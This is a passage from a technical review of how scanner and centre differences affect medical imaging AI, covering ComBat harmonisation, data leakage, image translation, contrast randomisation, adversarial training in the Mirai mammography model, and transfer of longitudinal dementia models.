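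The other part followed people for years. Seventeen had a structural scan and then, a median of about five years later, follow-up scans on the same scanner and on a different one. Fourteen had diffusion scans on a similar plan, about three years apart. The study treated the yearly change measured on a single scanner as the true value and tested how closely the change measured between two different scanners matched it, with and without harmonisation.

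| | Diffusion measures | Structural measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner effect before harmonisation | Significant in most regions | Not significant |
| Effect of harmonisation on scanner differences | Large reduction | Mostly none, larger for ventricles with two methods |
| Match with true yearly change, unadjusted | Mostly poor | Mostly good |
| Match with true yearly change, harmonised | Mostly good | Slightly worse |

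Harmonisation therefore removed scanner differences from the diffusion measurements and recovered real change that those differences had hidden. The structural measurements had no scanner differences to remove, and harmonisation made some of them worse. The harm was clearest for the thickness of the whole cortex, with every method, and for the volume of the ventricles, with every method except longitudinal ComBat. Ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM increased the scanner effect on ventricular volume by three percentage points.

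Richter and colleagues suggest that scanners may affect fluid differently from tissue. That would violate ComBat's assumption that a scanner affects different regions in similar ways, and the method would pull its estimate for the ventricles towards an average that comes mostly from tissue. Using empirical Bayes to share information across regions still seems better than estimating each region separately, because a version of ComBat without empirical Bayes obscured real structural change in most regions.

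Longitudinal and ordinary ComBat performed similarly overall. In the pairs of scans taken close together, ordinary ComBat left a smaller scanner effect in the white matter of the upper brain (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for longitudinal ComBat). Richter and colleagues also split the volunteers into two random groups 1,000 times and counted how often a statistical test found a difference between the groups, which would be a false positive. All methods stayed near the expected rate of 5%, but longitudinal ComBat gave slightly fewer false positives than ordinary ComBat. They recommend longitudinal ComBat for longitudinal diffusion data and ordinary ComBat for single scans. The comparison may overstate how well longitudinal ComBat performs in other studies, because every volunteer had follow-up scans on both the same scanner and a different one, which is rare elsewhere.

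The structural result comes from a favourable case. Karakuzu and colleagues distinguish harmonisation from standardisation, in which every machine measures the same thing in the same way from the start. Cambridge and Turku had largely standardised their structural scans by using one manufacturer, one magnet strength and identical settings, so there was little to correct. The study was also too small to rule out modest effects. The Basel and Leipzig studies described earlier did find clear offsets in brain volumes.

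A different group of travelling subjects gave the opposite result. *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization* (2025) reports scans of 14 people on four scanners. Before harmonisation, 40 of 82 structural measurements differed significantly between scanners, and after ComBat none did. But agreement between scans of the same person rose only from 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that much of the disagreement was random noise, which no harmonisation can remove.

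It therefore makes sense to measure the scanner effect before deciding whether to correct it. Most studies have no travelling subjects and harmonise as a precaution, which may do more harm than good if their scans already match.

### Leakage through harmonisation

Developers test a model on people who were not in its training data. If they harmonise everyone's measurements before splitting the data into training and test sets, the test data influence the adjustment. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model and makes its results misleading.

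Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured the size of this problem in brain scans of 1,740 healthy people aged 5 to 87. The scans came from 36 datasets, each from one centre with one scanner and protocol. From each scan they extracted cortical thickness and fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds, then trained a classifier to recognise the centre. If harmonisation has worked, the classifier should do no better than guessing. The table shows its accuracy for cortical thickness, with each centre weighted equally.

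| Age group | Centres | Guessing | Not harmonised | Harmonised before the split | Harmonised using training data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 11 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Adolescents | 9 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Adults | 12 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All ages | 36 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

ComBat removed most of the information about the centre under both procedures. But in children, harmonising before the split made the removal look complete, while the correct procedure showed that some information remained. Fractal dimension followed the same pattern, with the largest gap between procedures in adolescents (0.16 compared with 0.22). Under the correct procedure, only adult cortical thickness gave a result statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

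The leak was clearer in simulated data. With ten centres of 25 people each, guessing is right 10% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 10.0% when the team fitted ComBat on the training data and 9.6% on a separate set of people, but only 5.4% when the team harmonised before the split.

Accuracy falls below guessing because of the leak, not because harmonisation was especially thorough. ComBat brings each centre's average to nearly the same value. If a person in the test set lies above that value, the people from her centre in the training set must average slightly below it. The classifier then learns to associate high values with other centres and misclassifies her. The distortion shrinks as centres grow, because each person has less influence on the average. With 250 people per centre, accuracy was 8.5%.

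Leakage also affected predictions of age. In simulations with 36 centres of 25 people each, harmonising before the split gave an average error of 7.3 years, compared with 8.1 years on separate people. The difference was much smaller in the real data, where the error when using cortical thickness across all ages was 7.35 years with the leak and 7.55 without it. In children, the error was slightly larger with the leak. Leakage is therefore a serious problem mainly for studies with many small centres.

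Fitting ComBat on the training data does not close every leak. The adjustment formula can be rearranged as

adjusted y = (y − γ)/δ + m(1 − 1/δ)

Unless δ is exactly 1, the adjusted measurement keeps part of the expected value m, which depends on the variables the analyst included in x. Marzi and colleagues included age, so adjusting a test person's scan required that person's true age, which the model was then supposed to predict.

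Including diagnosis in the harmonisation model raises the same difficulty. If dementia lowers the expected volume by 200 mm³ and δ is 1.1, two identical scans with different diagnostic labels differ by 18 mm³ after harmonisation. The adjustment is also impossible for a new patient in a clinic, whose diagnosis is unknown. Leaving diagnosis out avoids this but risks removing the effect of the disease along with that of the scanner. An analyst who only wants to know how a disease affects the brain can include diagnosis safely, but someone building a diagnostic model has to accept the problems of either including it or leaving it out.

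The experiment also does not show whether harmonisation improves prediction. Marzi and colleagues did not report the error in predicting age without harmonisation, and every centre contributed to both the training and the test data.

### DeepComBat

ComBat adjusts one region at a time, so it can miss scanner effects on how regions vary together. For example, errors in frontal and temporal thickness may tend to go in the same direction on one scanner and in opposite directions on another. After ComBat, each region's average and spread can match exactly across scanners, while a neural network can still identify the scanner from the relationships between regions. CovBat, a variant of ComBat, corrects these correlations, and DeepComBat uses a neural network to look for more complicated patterns.

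Its network compresses a person's 62 thickness values into 16 numbers. ComBat adjusts these numbers, and the network then rebuilds the 62 thicknesses from them as if the scan had come from a chosen reference scanner. The rebuilt values are never exact, so ComBat separately adjusts what the network failed to reproduce, and the method adds this back at the end.

Hu and colleagues tested DeepComBat on one scan from each of the 663 ADNI participants, 280 from Siemens machines and 383 from Philips or GE. They checked whether one manufacturer was unusually common among each person's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar cortex. They also measured how strongly the cortical thicknesses still reflected sex and Alzheimer's disease. The last two columns of the table give −log₁₀ p, so a higher number means stronger statistical evidence of a difference, and 2 corresponds to p = 0.01.

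| Method | Neighbourhoods with an unusual mix of scanners | Evidence for sex | Evidence for disease status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25.5 | 15.6 |
| ComBat | 24% | 22.1 | 15.2 |
| CovBat | 7% | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| DeepComBat | 5% | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| gcVAE | 55% | 0.4 | 11.7 |

DeepComBat removed the most scanner information by this measure, though CovBat, a much simpler method, came close. Classifiers were also least accurate at identifying the manufacturer after DeepComBat. However, DeepComBat was no better than ComBat for single regions, and Hu and colleagues consider ComBat sufficient for studies that analyse one region at a time.

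DeepComBat reduced the evidence for sex differences more than any other method except gcVAE. Hu and colleagues suggest that the unadjusted figure was too high, because 61% of the people scanned on Philips and GE machines were men, compared with 52% on Siemens. That is plausible, but DeepComBat could equally have removed some real biological differences. Without travelling subjects, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

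A single check can be misleading, as results from the older network gcVAE show. When the team tested the thickness of one region at a time, the differences between healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease looked far stronger after gcVAE than in the original data. This happened because gcVAE discarded whatever it could not reproduce, which made people within each group look artificially alike. When the team analysed the regions together, the thicknesses had lost nearly all information about a person's sex. The team ran gcVAE with settings chosen for another dataset, so better tuning might have helped.

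Hu and colleagues harmonised all 663 people's data before dividing them for the classifier tests, a procedure that Marzi and colleagues found to exaggerate success. The bias is probably small with only two large groups of scanners, but it could affect a close comparison between DeepComBat and CovBat. DeepComBat also receives age, sex and diagnosis as inputs, so testing how well a classifier can recover them after harmonisation is partly circular. It also treats every scan as coming from a different person, so it is currently unsuitable for repeated scans.

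### New patients and new centres

A finished model has to work on people who were not in the original data. If those people were scanned on a scanner that was in the original data, developers can save the estimates of γ and δ and apply them to the new scans. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* (2026) does this, fitting ComBat on the training data and applying the result to the test data.

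Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025), in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, tested how well saved ComBat estimates work on new people. They used diffusion scans of 314 adolescents from two American sites, one with a GE scanner and one with a Siemens. They fitted ComBat on 50 to 110 people per site, used the saved estimates to adjust 20 new people per site, and repeated this 1,000 times with different people. The saved estimates reduced the differences between the sites, especially when the original fit included more people, but never matched ComBat fitted on everyone. A study could add roughly 10% to 25% more people in this way for fractional anisotropy, and up to 10% for mean diffusivity, before the combined data showed clear differences between sites again.

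Part of this shortfall may arise because ComBat fitted on everyone is tested on the same people whose data were used to fit it, as in the leaked experiments. It even made the two sites more alike than two random groups from a single site, which Fitzgerald and Talavage regard as possible over-harmonisation. Two groups of people always differ a little by chance, and ComBat removes that difference along with the one between scanners. Saved estimates cannot remove chance differences in new people, so their results are a more realistic guide to what to expect.

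ComBat has no saved parameters for a scanner that was absent from the fit. *Distributed Harmonization* explains that ComBat must then re-estimate all its parameters with data from every site, which takes substantial resources and is often impossible when hospitals cannot share records. The paper proposes sorting sites into clusters, each with one shared set of parameters. A new site could use its cluster's parameters, provided that someone can work out which cluster it belongs to.

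Two studies of tumour measurements come close to testing prediction at a new centre, but neither does so fully. *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features* (2020) trained models of cervical cancer on 119 patients from Brest and tested them on 78 from Nantes and Montreal. However, the researchers used ComBat to harmonise all three centres together, so the harmonisation relied on data from the test centres. *A transfer learning approach to facilitate ComBat-based harmonization of multicentre radiomic features* (2021) kept Nantes out of the first harmonisation and treated it as a new centre, but the training data for its prediction models included patients from all three centres. According to Fitzgerald and Talavage, the transferred adjustment harmonised the data slightly less well than a full fit but led to similar predictions.

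A new hospital would have to supply a batch of scans before it could use the model, and the mix of patients in that batch would affect the correction. In the comparison of dementia cohorts described earlier, 18% of ADNI participants had dementia at the first visit, compared with 38% in the Singapore memory clinics. If dementia lowers hippocampal volume by 600 mm³, as in the example above, the clinics' average would be 120 mm³ lower even with identical scanners. Without the diagnoses, ComBat would treat this difference as a scanner offset and add about 120 mm³ to every Singapore patient's volume relative to ADNI. A model trained on ADNI would then underestimate these patients' risk.

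## Can images or training be changed so that the centre matters less?

ComBat cannot help a network that takes scans as input, but developers can change the images beforehand or change how the network learns. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, by Su, Guo and colleagues, relates the choice to what a new centre can share. If it shares labelled scans, developers can continue training the model on them (fine-tuning). If it shares scans without labels, they can make the images or features from the original and new centres more alike. If it shares nothing, they have to prepare the model for unfamiliar scanners in advance (domain generalisation).

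Su and colleagues define the problem as one where only the images differ between centres, so a given image means the same chance of disease at every centre. This assumption usually fails when the disease is more common at one centre, and methods that make centres look alike can then do harm.

### Matching the brightness of images

Intensity normalisation puts all scans on a common brightness scale. A simple version subtracts the scan's mean brightness from every point and divides by the standard deviation (SD):

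x′ = (x − mean)/SD

Suppose a brain scan contains equal amounts of fluid, grey matter and white matter, with brightness values of 20, 60 and 100. The normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A scanner that doubles every value and adds 10 produces 50, 130 and 210, which normalise to the same numbers. But if new settings raise grey matter to 80 and leave the other two tissues unchanged, its normalised value becomes 0.39 instead of 0. The method therefore corrects changes in overall brightness but not changes in the contrast between tissues.

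Disease can also change the result. If the brain shrinks and fluid grows from a third of the image to 40%, with the rest split equally between the other tissues, the normalised value of grey matter rises from 0 to 0.12 even on the same scanner. Histogram matching, a stronger method, gives every scan the same distribution of brightness as a reference scan. It would correct the change in contrast, but if the reference is one third fluid, it would also brighten the patient's extra fluid to the level of grey matter, hiding part of the shrinkage from the network.

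Normalisation takes little effort and is usually worth doing, but it leaves serious scanner effects. The Duke prostate model's performance fell to chance even though its images were already on a common scale, and adjusting brightness did not remove the offset in Basel.

### Redrawing a scan in another scanner's style

Image translation uses a network to redraw a scan from scanner A as if it came from scanner B. A common choice is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces the new image and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real scans taken on B. The generator learns to make the two harder to tell apart.

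Few people have scans on both machines, so there is usually no correct answer to compare the new image with. Many designs therefore add a second generator, F, which converts the image back to A's style, and penalise the difference from the original:

|F(G(x)) − x|

Su and colleagues also describe a shape-consistency method, which is meant to preserve anatomy during translation.

These safeguards do not guarantee that a small lesion is preserved. The discriminator favours images that look typical of scanner B, so training can push G to remove lesions if B was mostly used for healthy people, or to add them if B was used for sicker people. A round lesion 5 mm across has a volume of about 65 mm³, or roughly 0.005% of a brain, so losing it barely changes an error averaged over the whole image. Translating the image back with F is not a reliable check either, because G can leave a faint pattern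 from which F restores the missing lesion.

Such errors are especially harmful when a doctor compares two scans. Suppose a patient with multiple sclerosis has the same lesions on both scans, and a hospital translates the first scan to match its new machine. If the translation erases a lesion, the follow-up appears to show a new one, and if it adds a lesion, one appears to have healed.

Mammography models may be vulnerable too. According to *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features*, a version of Mirai restricted to calcifications (tiny mineral deposits in the breast) predicted five-year risk as well as the full model, with an AUC of 0.66 for both. A version restricted to masses scored 0.57. A translation network that smoothed away calcifications could therefore remove most of the information Mirai relies on.

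### Training on random contrasts

Contrast randomisation leaves the patient's scan as it is and makes the training images more varied. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, used it to train a network that outlines brain structures without ever training on a real scan. Each training image starts from a label map, a 3D map of which structure occupies each point of a brain. The program then goes through these steps:

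1. It rotates, stretches, shifts and warps the map at random.
2. It draws a random mean brightness μ and spread σ for each structure, then gives every point in structure k a value from the normal distribution N(μₖ, σₖ²).
3. It multiplies the image by a smooth random field, which imitates the uneven brightness of real MRI, and bends the brightness scale by a random amount.
4. It picks a random slice direction, spacing and thickness, blurs and shrinks the image to match, and enlarges it again to full resolution.

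The network receives the finished image and learns to recover the warped label map. The hippocampus may have a brightness of 0.3 in one image and 0.8 in the next, so the network can't identify it by brightness alone and has to use the shapes and relative positions of structures. Many of the images look nothing like a real scan, but Billot and colleagues argue that real contrasts fall within the range the network has learned to handle. They tested SynthSeg on 5,000 scans, including CT and several types of MRI. It was almost as accurate as conventional networks on the kind of scan those networks were trained on, and far more accurate on other kinds.

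SynthSeg does not correct geometric distortion. Training warps the label map together with the image, so the model learns to outline the shape in the image, even if it is distorted. If a real scanner stretches the brain by 1%, SynthSeg would probably outline the stretched brain and report the wrong volume.

SynthSeg's approach is also much easier to apply to anatomy than to prognosis. A label map determines where the hippocampus is, but not whether a woman will develop breast cancer in four years. A longitudinal model can still benefit by taking the volumes SynthSeg measures as input instead of the images.

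### Tests on repeated scans of the same people

In *UltimateSynth*, Adams, Huynh and colleagues (2025) compared SynthSeg with their own network on scans of ten people from the ON-Harmony travelling-subject study, taken on six scanners. Both networks learn from artificial images. SynthSeg's method gives each structure a random brightness, whereas theirs calculates brightness from tissue properties such as T1 and T2 and from the scanner's settings.

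Across 160 scans, the measured volume of a structure varied within a person by an average of 7.34% with SynthSeg and 3.42% with the physics-based network. Even 3.42% is more than a hippocampus shrinks in three years if it loses 1% a year. However, the test mixed T1-weighted and FLAIR MRI scans, whereas a clinic would normally compare scans of the same type, so the variation due to the scanner alone is probably smaller.

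This comparison is fairer than the team's larger test on 150,000 simulated images, which came from the same simulator that produced the new network's training data. In that test, the variation was 16.41% for SynthSeg and 3.35% for the new network.

A method can give consistent results on repeat scans without being able to measure disease. *USLR*, which processes all of a person's brain scans together, made SynthSeg's volumes more consistent between two scans from the same session. But it notes that an algorithm that always reported the average of the two scans would be perfectly consistent and would never detect change. A useful test therefore also needs scans taken years apart, as in the Cambridge and Turku study.

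Changing the software can cause a larger error than changing the scanner. *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions* compared seven programs on same-day scans from six machines and found that the choice of program affected the measured volumes most. A hospital that switches to a more robust program should therefore rerun patients' old scans through it, rather than compare new volumes with those from the previous program.

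### Penalising features that reveal the device

Adversarial training can also act on a network's internal features instead of its images. The main network turns a scan into features and uses them to predict the disease. A second network, the discriminator, receives those features and predicts which device took the scan. Its loss is

L_device = −log(probability it gives to the correct device)

The discriminator learns to make this loss small. The main network learns to minimise

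L = L_disease − λL_device

where L_disease is its error in predicting the disease. Because of the minus sign, it gains when the discriminator does badly. The number λ sets how much accuracy it will give up for this.

Suppose there are two devices and the discriminator gives the correct one a probability of 90%, so L_device is 0.105. A change to the features would lower that probability to 50%, raising L_device to 0.693, but would also raise L_disease from 0.300 to 0.320. With λ = 0.1, the total loss falls from 0.289 to 0.251, so training favours the change. With λ = 0.02, the total rises from 0.298 to 0.306, so training favours keeping the device information.

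This method can remove signs of disease if disease rates differ between centres. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images showed pneumonia. A perfect pneumonia model would give positive results at those two rates, so its results would help to reveal the hospital. If training forces the model to give positive results at the same rate q in both hospitals, with q between those two rates, its error rate must be at least 34.2% − q at Mount Sinai and q − 1.2% at the NIH. These add up to 33 percentage points, so with equal numbers of images from each hospital, the model would be wrong at least 16.5% of the time. That is hardly better than calling every image pneumonia-free, which would be wrong 17.7% of the time.

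Conditional adversarial training reduces this problem by also giving the discriminator the outcome, or the main network's prediction of it. Training then penalises the features only for information about the device that the difference in disease doesn't explain. As with ComBat, this cannot work if one centre has only patients and the other only healthy people.

### How Mirai uses adversarial training

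Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years from the four standard views of a mammogram. Its developers wanted its predictions to be independent of the mammography machine because, according to MIT's *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer*, ordinary training gave inconsistent predictions before and after a change of machine, even within one hospital.

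Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. The images came from two Hologic machines, the Lorad Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions, and the discriminator had to predict which machine took each mammogram. Adding the discriminator at the start prevented the model from converging, so the team trained it in two stages. They first left out the discriminator and trained the part of the model that extracts features from each view. They then froze that part and trained the remaining layers against the discriminator, updating the discriminator three times for every update to Mirai.

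To check the result, Yala and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the machine from Mirai's risk scores. Its AUC was 0.76 without adversarial training and 0.50, or chance level, with it. The scores therefore no longer revealed the machine, but some of Mirai's internal features may still have contained this information.

The hospital's data suited the method because cancer rates were similar for both machines. In the training set, cancer followed 2.5% of examinations on the older machine and 2.4% on the newer one, so hiding the machine required little loss of information about cancer. All 220 training examinations with no recorded machine were followed by cancer, so a model that took the machine as an input could have learned to predict cancer whenever that entry was missing.

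Yala and colleagues then tested Mirai at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. They compared it with Image-Only DL, an earlier model trained on the same Massachusetts data without a discriminator. The last two rows of the table show the share of future cancers that each model found with a cut-off chosen in Massachusetts. These rows exclude cancers diagnosed within six months.

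| | Massachusetts | Sweden | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index, Image-Only DL | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C-index, Mirai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Future cancers found, Image-Only DL | 32.9% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Future cancers found, Mirai | 39.7% | 26.0% | 37.4% |

Image-Only DL still ranked women reasonably well abroad, but its scores were so much lower there that the American cut-off flagged almost nobody. Mirai's scores were more stable, but the same cut-off still flagged 14.8% of women without future cancer in Massachusetts, 6.9% in Sweden and 11.5% in Taiwan.

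Adversarial training may have contributed to this stability, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because Mirai also combines the four views differently, estimates risk factors from the image and predicts risk year by year. All three hospitals used Hologic machines, so the foreign tests covered new populations but no new manufacturer. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Mirai on unfamiliar devices.

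### Later tests of Mirai

Several later studies tested Mirai more widely. *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, in The ASCO Post, reports a study in which the developers added four hospitals to the original three. *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) used data from the Mayo Clinic, and *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 67,019 women at one centre. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025), a review, covers Arasu and colleagues' large comparison of several models. *Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* tested Mirai in British screening, and *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) tested it in Mexico.

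| Source | Setting | Cancers | C-index or AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ASCO Post | Four more hospitals in the US, Israel and Brazil | 1,570 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* | Mayo Clinic | 250 | 0.71 |
| Hall | One centre, one manufacturer | – | 0.71 |
| Strand | Comparison of several models | – | 0.67 |
| *Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* | British screening | 524 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
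| Avendano and colleagues | Mexico, Hologic machines | 65 | 0.63 |
| Avendano and colleagues | Mexico, IMS machines | 11 | 0.55 |

The later results are mostly lower, partly because the tasks were harder. The developers' figures include cancers found soon after the mammogram, some of which were probably already visible. With those cancers excluded, the developers' range across hospitals falls to 0.69–0.78, according to Avendano and colleagues. The British study counted only interval cancers and left out those found at screening.

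The Mexican result is harder to explain. Mirai scored only 0.63 even on Hologic machines, so an unfamiliar manufacturer cannot be the whole reason. The study included women with breast implants or a previous cancer, whom the Swedish test had excluded. On IMS machines Mirai's score was close to chance, but that group had only 11 cancers, and the confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.69. Mirai also predicted lower risks on the IMS machines, where the cut-off that cleared 90% of women without cancer was 0.017, compared with 0.033 on Hologic. The scanner may not be the cause, because cancer was also less common in the IMS group (1.6% compared with 2.7%), and the predicted number of cancers was almost exactly right in both groups.

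Two other studies suggest that Mirai's accuracy still varies between machines. In the British study, the two sites used different mammography systems, and Mirai was more accurate at one of them for cancers in the second and third years after screening (RSNA, *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer*, 2025). *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* (Allegretto, 2025) reports preliminary American results from 1,763 women with cancer, in which the two-year AUC differed significantly between types of machine. Differences between the women may explain some of this variation. Strand recommends validating such models separately on every type of equipment.

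Calibration has also varied. The ratio of observed to predicted cancers was 0.99 in Mexico and 0.96 at the Mayo Clinic. Strand cites a ratio of 0.50 from the comparison by Arasu and colleagues, which means that Mirai predicted twice as many cancers as occurred. The Mayo Clinic study also found a ratio of 0.68 for invasive cancers and concluded that Mirai overestimates their risk. But only 176 of the 250 cancers were invasive, and 0.96 × 176/250 is 0.68. The apparent overestimate is what one would expect from a model that predicts all breast cancers, including those not yet invasive.

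### Do special training methods beat pooled training?

The baseline for judging these methods is pooled training, which combines the data from all available centres and minimises the average error. DomainBed, a set of tests that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2020, made this comparison mainly on photographs and handwritten digits. When every method had the same network and amount of tuning, none beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier gains had apparently come from comparisons with weak baselines.

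DomainBed's results may not apply to medical scans. Scanner differences are often subtler than the difference between a photograph and a sketch, and developers know which machine took each image. But DomainBed does show why comparing Mirai with Image-Only DL is not enough to tell whether the discriminator helps. A clean test would train Mirai twice on the same images, with and without the discriminator, and compare the two versions on images from a manufacturer absent from training.

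Another question is whether large pretrained networks make special training unnecessary. *MamaDino* (2026) compares Mirai with a newer model built on the general-purpose vision network DINOv3. On test data from the same source as its training data, MamaDino had an AUC of 0.70–0.75 across age groups, slightly higher than Mirai's. On an outside cohort from Oxford, both models had AUCs of about 0.66–0.69. Mirai did better in women under 60, and MamaDino did as well or better in older women.

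The Oxford result is the fairer comparison, since the other cohort resembled MamaDino's training data, and MamaDino's advantage largely disappeared at Oxford. Its results by manufacturer follow a similar pattern. It was slightly better than Mirai on Hologic machines, which supplied most of its training images, and about equal on Siemens machines. These comparisons are between whole models, so they do not show how much adversarial training or pretraining contributed. They are consistent with the mammography benchmark discussed earlier, in which even the best pretrained models did poorly on some datasets.

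### Adapting a model to local scans

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on labelled scans from the new centre. Developers usually make small adjustments, and may change only the last layers, so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. Su and colleagues consider this suitable for small hospitals, but warn that a model can overfit when there are few local examples. They also describe a lighter approach for a model trained on several sites, where the sites share most of the network but each has its own feature normalisation. MS-Net, a prostate MRI network, works this way.

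Rothwell and colleagues suggest fine-tuning breast cancer models for unfamiliar mammography systems, but the outcomes needed to do this are hard to obtain. In their British data, about 1.1% of women developed cancer within five years. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 women would have around 110 cancers to use for fine-tuning, and would have to wait five years for them, by which time it may have replaced the machine. Fine-tuning is more practical for tasks such as outlining a tumour, where an expert can label new scans immediately. The benefit still varies, as the Duke test of adding images from the target scanner showed.

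Choosing a local cut-off requires much less. To flag the 10% of women at highest risk, a hospital needs only the model's scores for a representative set of its own mammograms, not the women's outcomes. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off set in advance to flag 10% of women at an American public hospital. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%), including 17 of the 25 whose cancers were detected at screening. The paper cites an earlier study by Friedewald and colleagues in which a cut-off meant to flag 14% of women flagged 29%. A local cut-off controls how many women need further tests, but it does not improve the model's ranking of them.

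Fine-tuning a model only on scans from a new scanner may make it less accurate on scans from the old one. This is a problem in long-term follow-up, where a patient's scans from both machines are compared. The local training set should therefore include scans from each machine, and ideally pairs from patients whose scanner changed between visits. The hospital should also rerun the updated model on earlier scans, as it should after any change of software.

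## What happens when centre and schedule change together?

A hospital that adopts a longitudinal model usually has different scanners, patients and visit schedules from those in the training data. Few studies test this directly. R-TNAG lost accuracy when its developers moved it from one phase of ADNI to the next, but both phases belong to the same research network. Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test, training five dementia models on ADNI and applying them without adjustment to AIBL, MACC and OASIS-3, which together included 2,312 people and 13,200 time points.

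The five models use the volumes of a few brain regions, which FreeSurfer measured on each MRI scan, along with cognitive scores and, in all but one model, past diagnoses. None takes the scans themselves as input, so the study shows only how well such measurements transfer. A network that takes the scans could do better or worse.

The table shows how the cohorts differ. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short test of memory and thinking, scored out of 30.

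| | ADNI | AIBL | MACC | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,111 | 402 | 650 | 1,260 |
| Mean visits per person | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Mean follow-up (years) | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Visits without MRI | 39% | 23% | 53% | 72% |
| Mean MMSE at first visit | 27.4 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 28.3 |

The models received the first half of each person's visits and predicted the diagnosis, MMSE score and ventricular volume at the remaining ones. The input averaged about four visits per person in ADNI, but only one or two in AIBL.

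*The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 33 teams entered 92 algorithms to forecast diagnosis, cognitive scores and ventricular volume for 219 people. The teams submitted their forecasts before the follow-up visits took place, so nobody could tune a model to the results. An entry called Frog came first overall and was best at predicting diagnosis, with an mAUC of 0.931, but it came tenth for ventricular volume. Its average error on cognitive scores was 4.85 points, worse than the 4.52 points for the best of 100 forecasts that simply added random noise to people's last known scores. All 219 people were existing ADNI participants, so TADPOLE did not test whether the models transfer to other centres.

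### Three ways to use an irregular history

Frog's main idea was the longitudinal-to-cross-sectional (L2C) transformation, which turns any visit history into a fixed list of summary features. Suppose a clinic wants to forecast the diagnosis of the hypothetical patient from the first section on day 2,265, a year after her last scan. L2C describes her hippocampus with seven numbers. The table also shows what they would be if she had missed her two middle scans. (Zhang and colleagues divided volumes by the size of the skull, which this example leaves out.)

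| Feature | All four scans | First and last only |
|---|---|---|
| Latest volume | 3,250 mm³ | 3,250 mm³ |
| Time since latest | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Latest rate of change | −39 mm³ a year | −69 mm³ a year |
| Lowest volume | 3,250 mm³ | 3,250 mm³ |
| Time since lowest | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Highest volume | 3,610 mm³ | 3,610 mm³ |
| Time since highest | 6.2 years | 6.2 years |

When half of the scans are missing, only one of the seven features changes. That feature is the rate of change, which is also the most exposed to a change of scanner. The rate is calculated from two scans on the same machine when all four scans are available, but from scans on different machines when only the first and last are. In the second case, an offset of 130 mm³ between the machines would account for 25 of the 69 mm³ a year.

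L2C does the same for the other volumes and the cognitive scores, and uses eight similar features for diagnosis. Adding age, sex and a few other details gives 70 features per person, whether they have had one visit or ten. Missing data also become less of a problem. If a person had an MRI scan at only one of four visits, L2C can still calculate all of these seven features except the rate of change.

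The number of visits still matters in less obvious ways. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, the lowest of four readings of an unchanged brain is on average 1.0% below the true value, while the lowest of two is 0.6% below. The lowest reading therefore tends to look slightly worse in people with more visits. These people also count for more in training, because Frog creates a training example from every pair of an earlier and a later visit. Someone with eight visits supplies 28 examples, while someone with three supplies only three.

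Zhang and colleagues tested three models that use L2C features. L2C-XGBw, the original Frog, has 15 XGBoost models, one for each combination of outcome and range of prediction horizons, such as 9 to 15 months. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. L2C-XGBnw drops the ranges and has one model per outcome. L2C-FNN replaces the trees with a single neural network that predicts all three outcomes at any horizon.

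The fourth model, MinimalRNN, is the recurrent network that Nguyen and colleagues built for ADNI. It moves forward a month at a time and updates its summary of the patient, h, with

hₜ = f hₜ₋₁ + (1 − f)uₜ

where u is the new month's information and f, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old summary remains. If one number in the summary is 2.0, the new information is 3.0 and f is 0.9, the result is 2.1. The network then predicts the next month's measurements from h. Because it fills months without a visit with its own predictions, as described earlier, a three-year gap produces a long chain of predictions based on predictions. If each step overestimated the growth of the ventricles by 0.1% of their volume, the error would reach 3.7% after 36 months.

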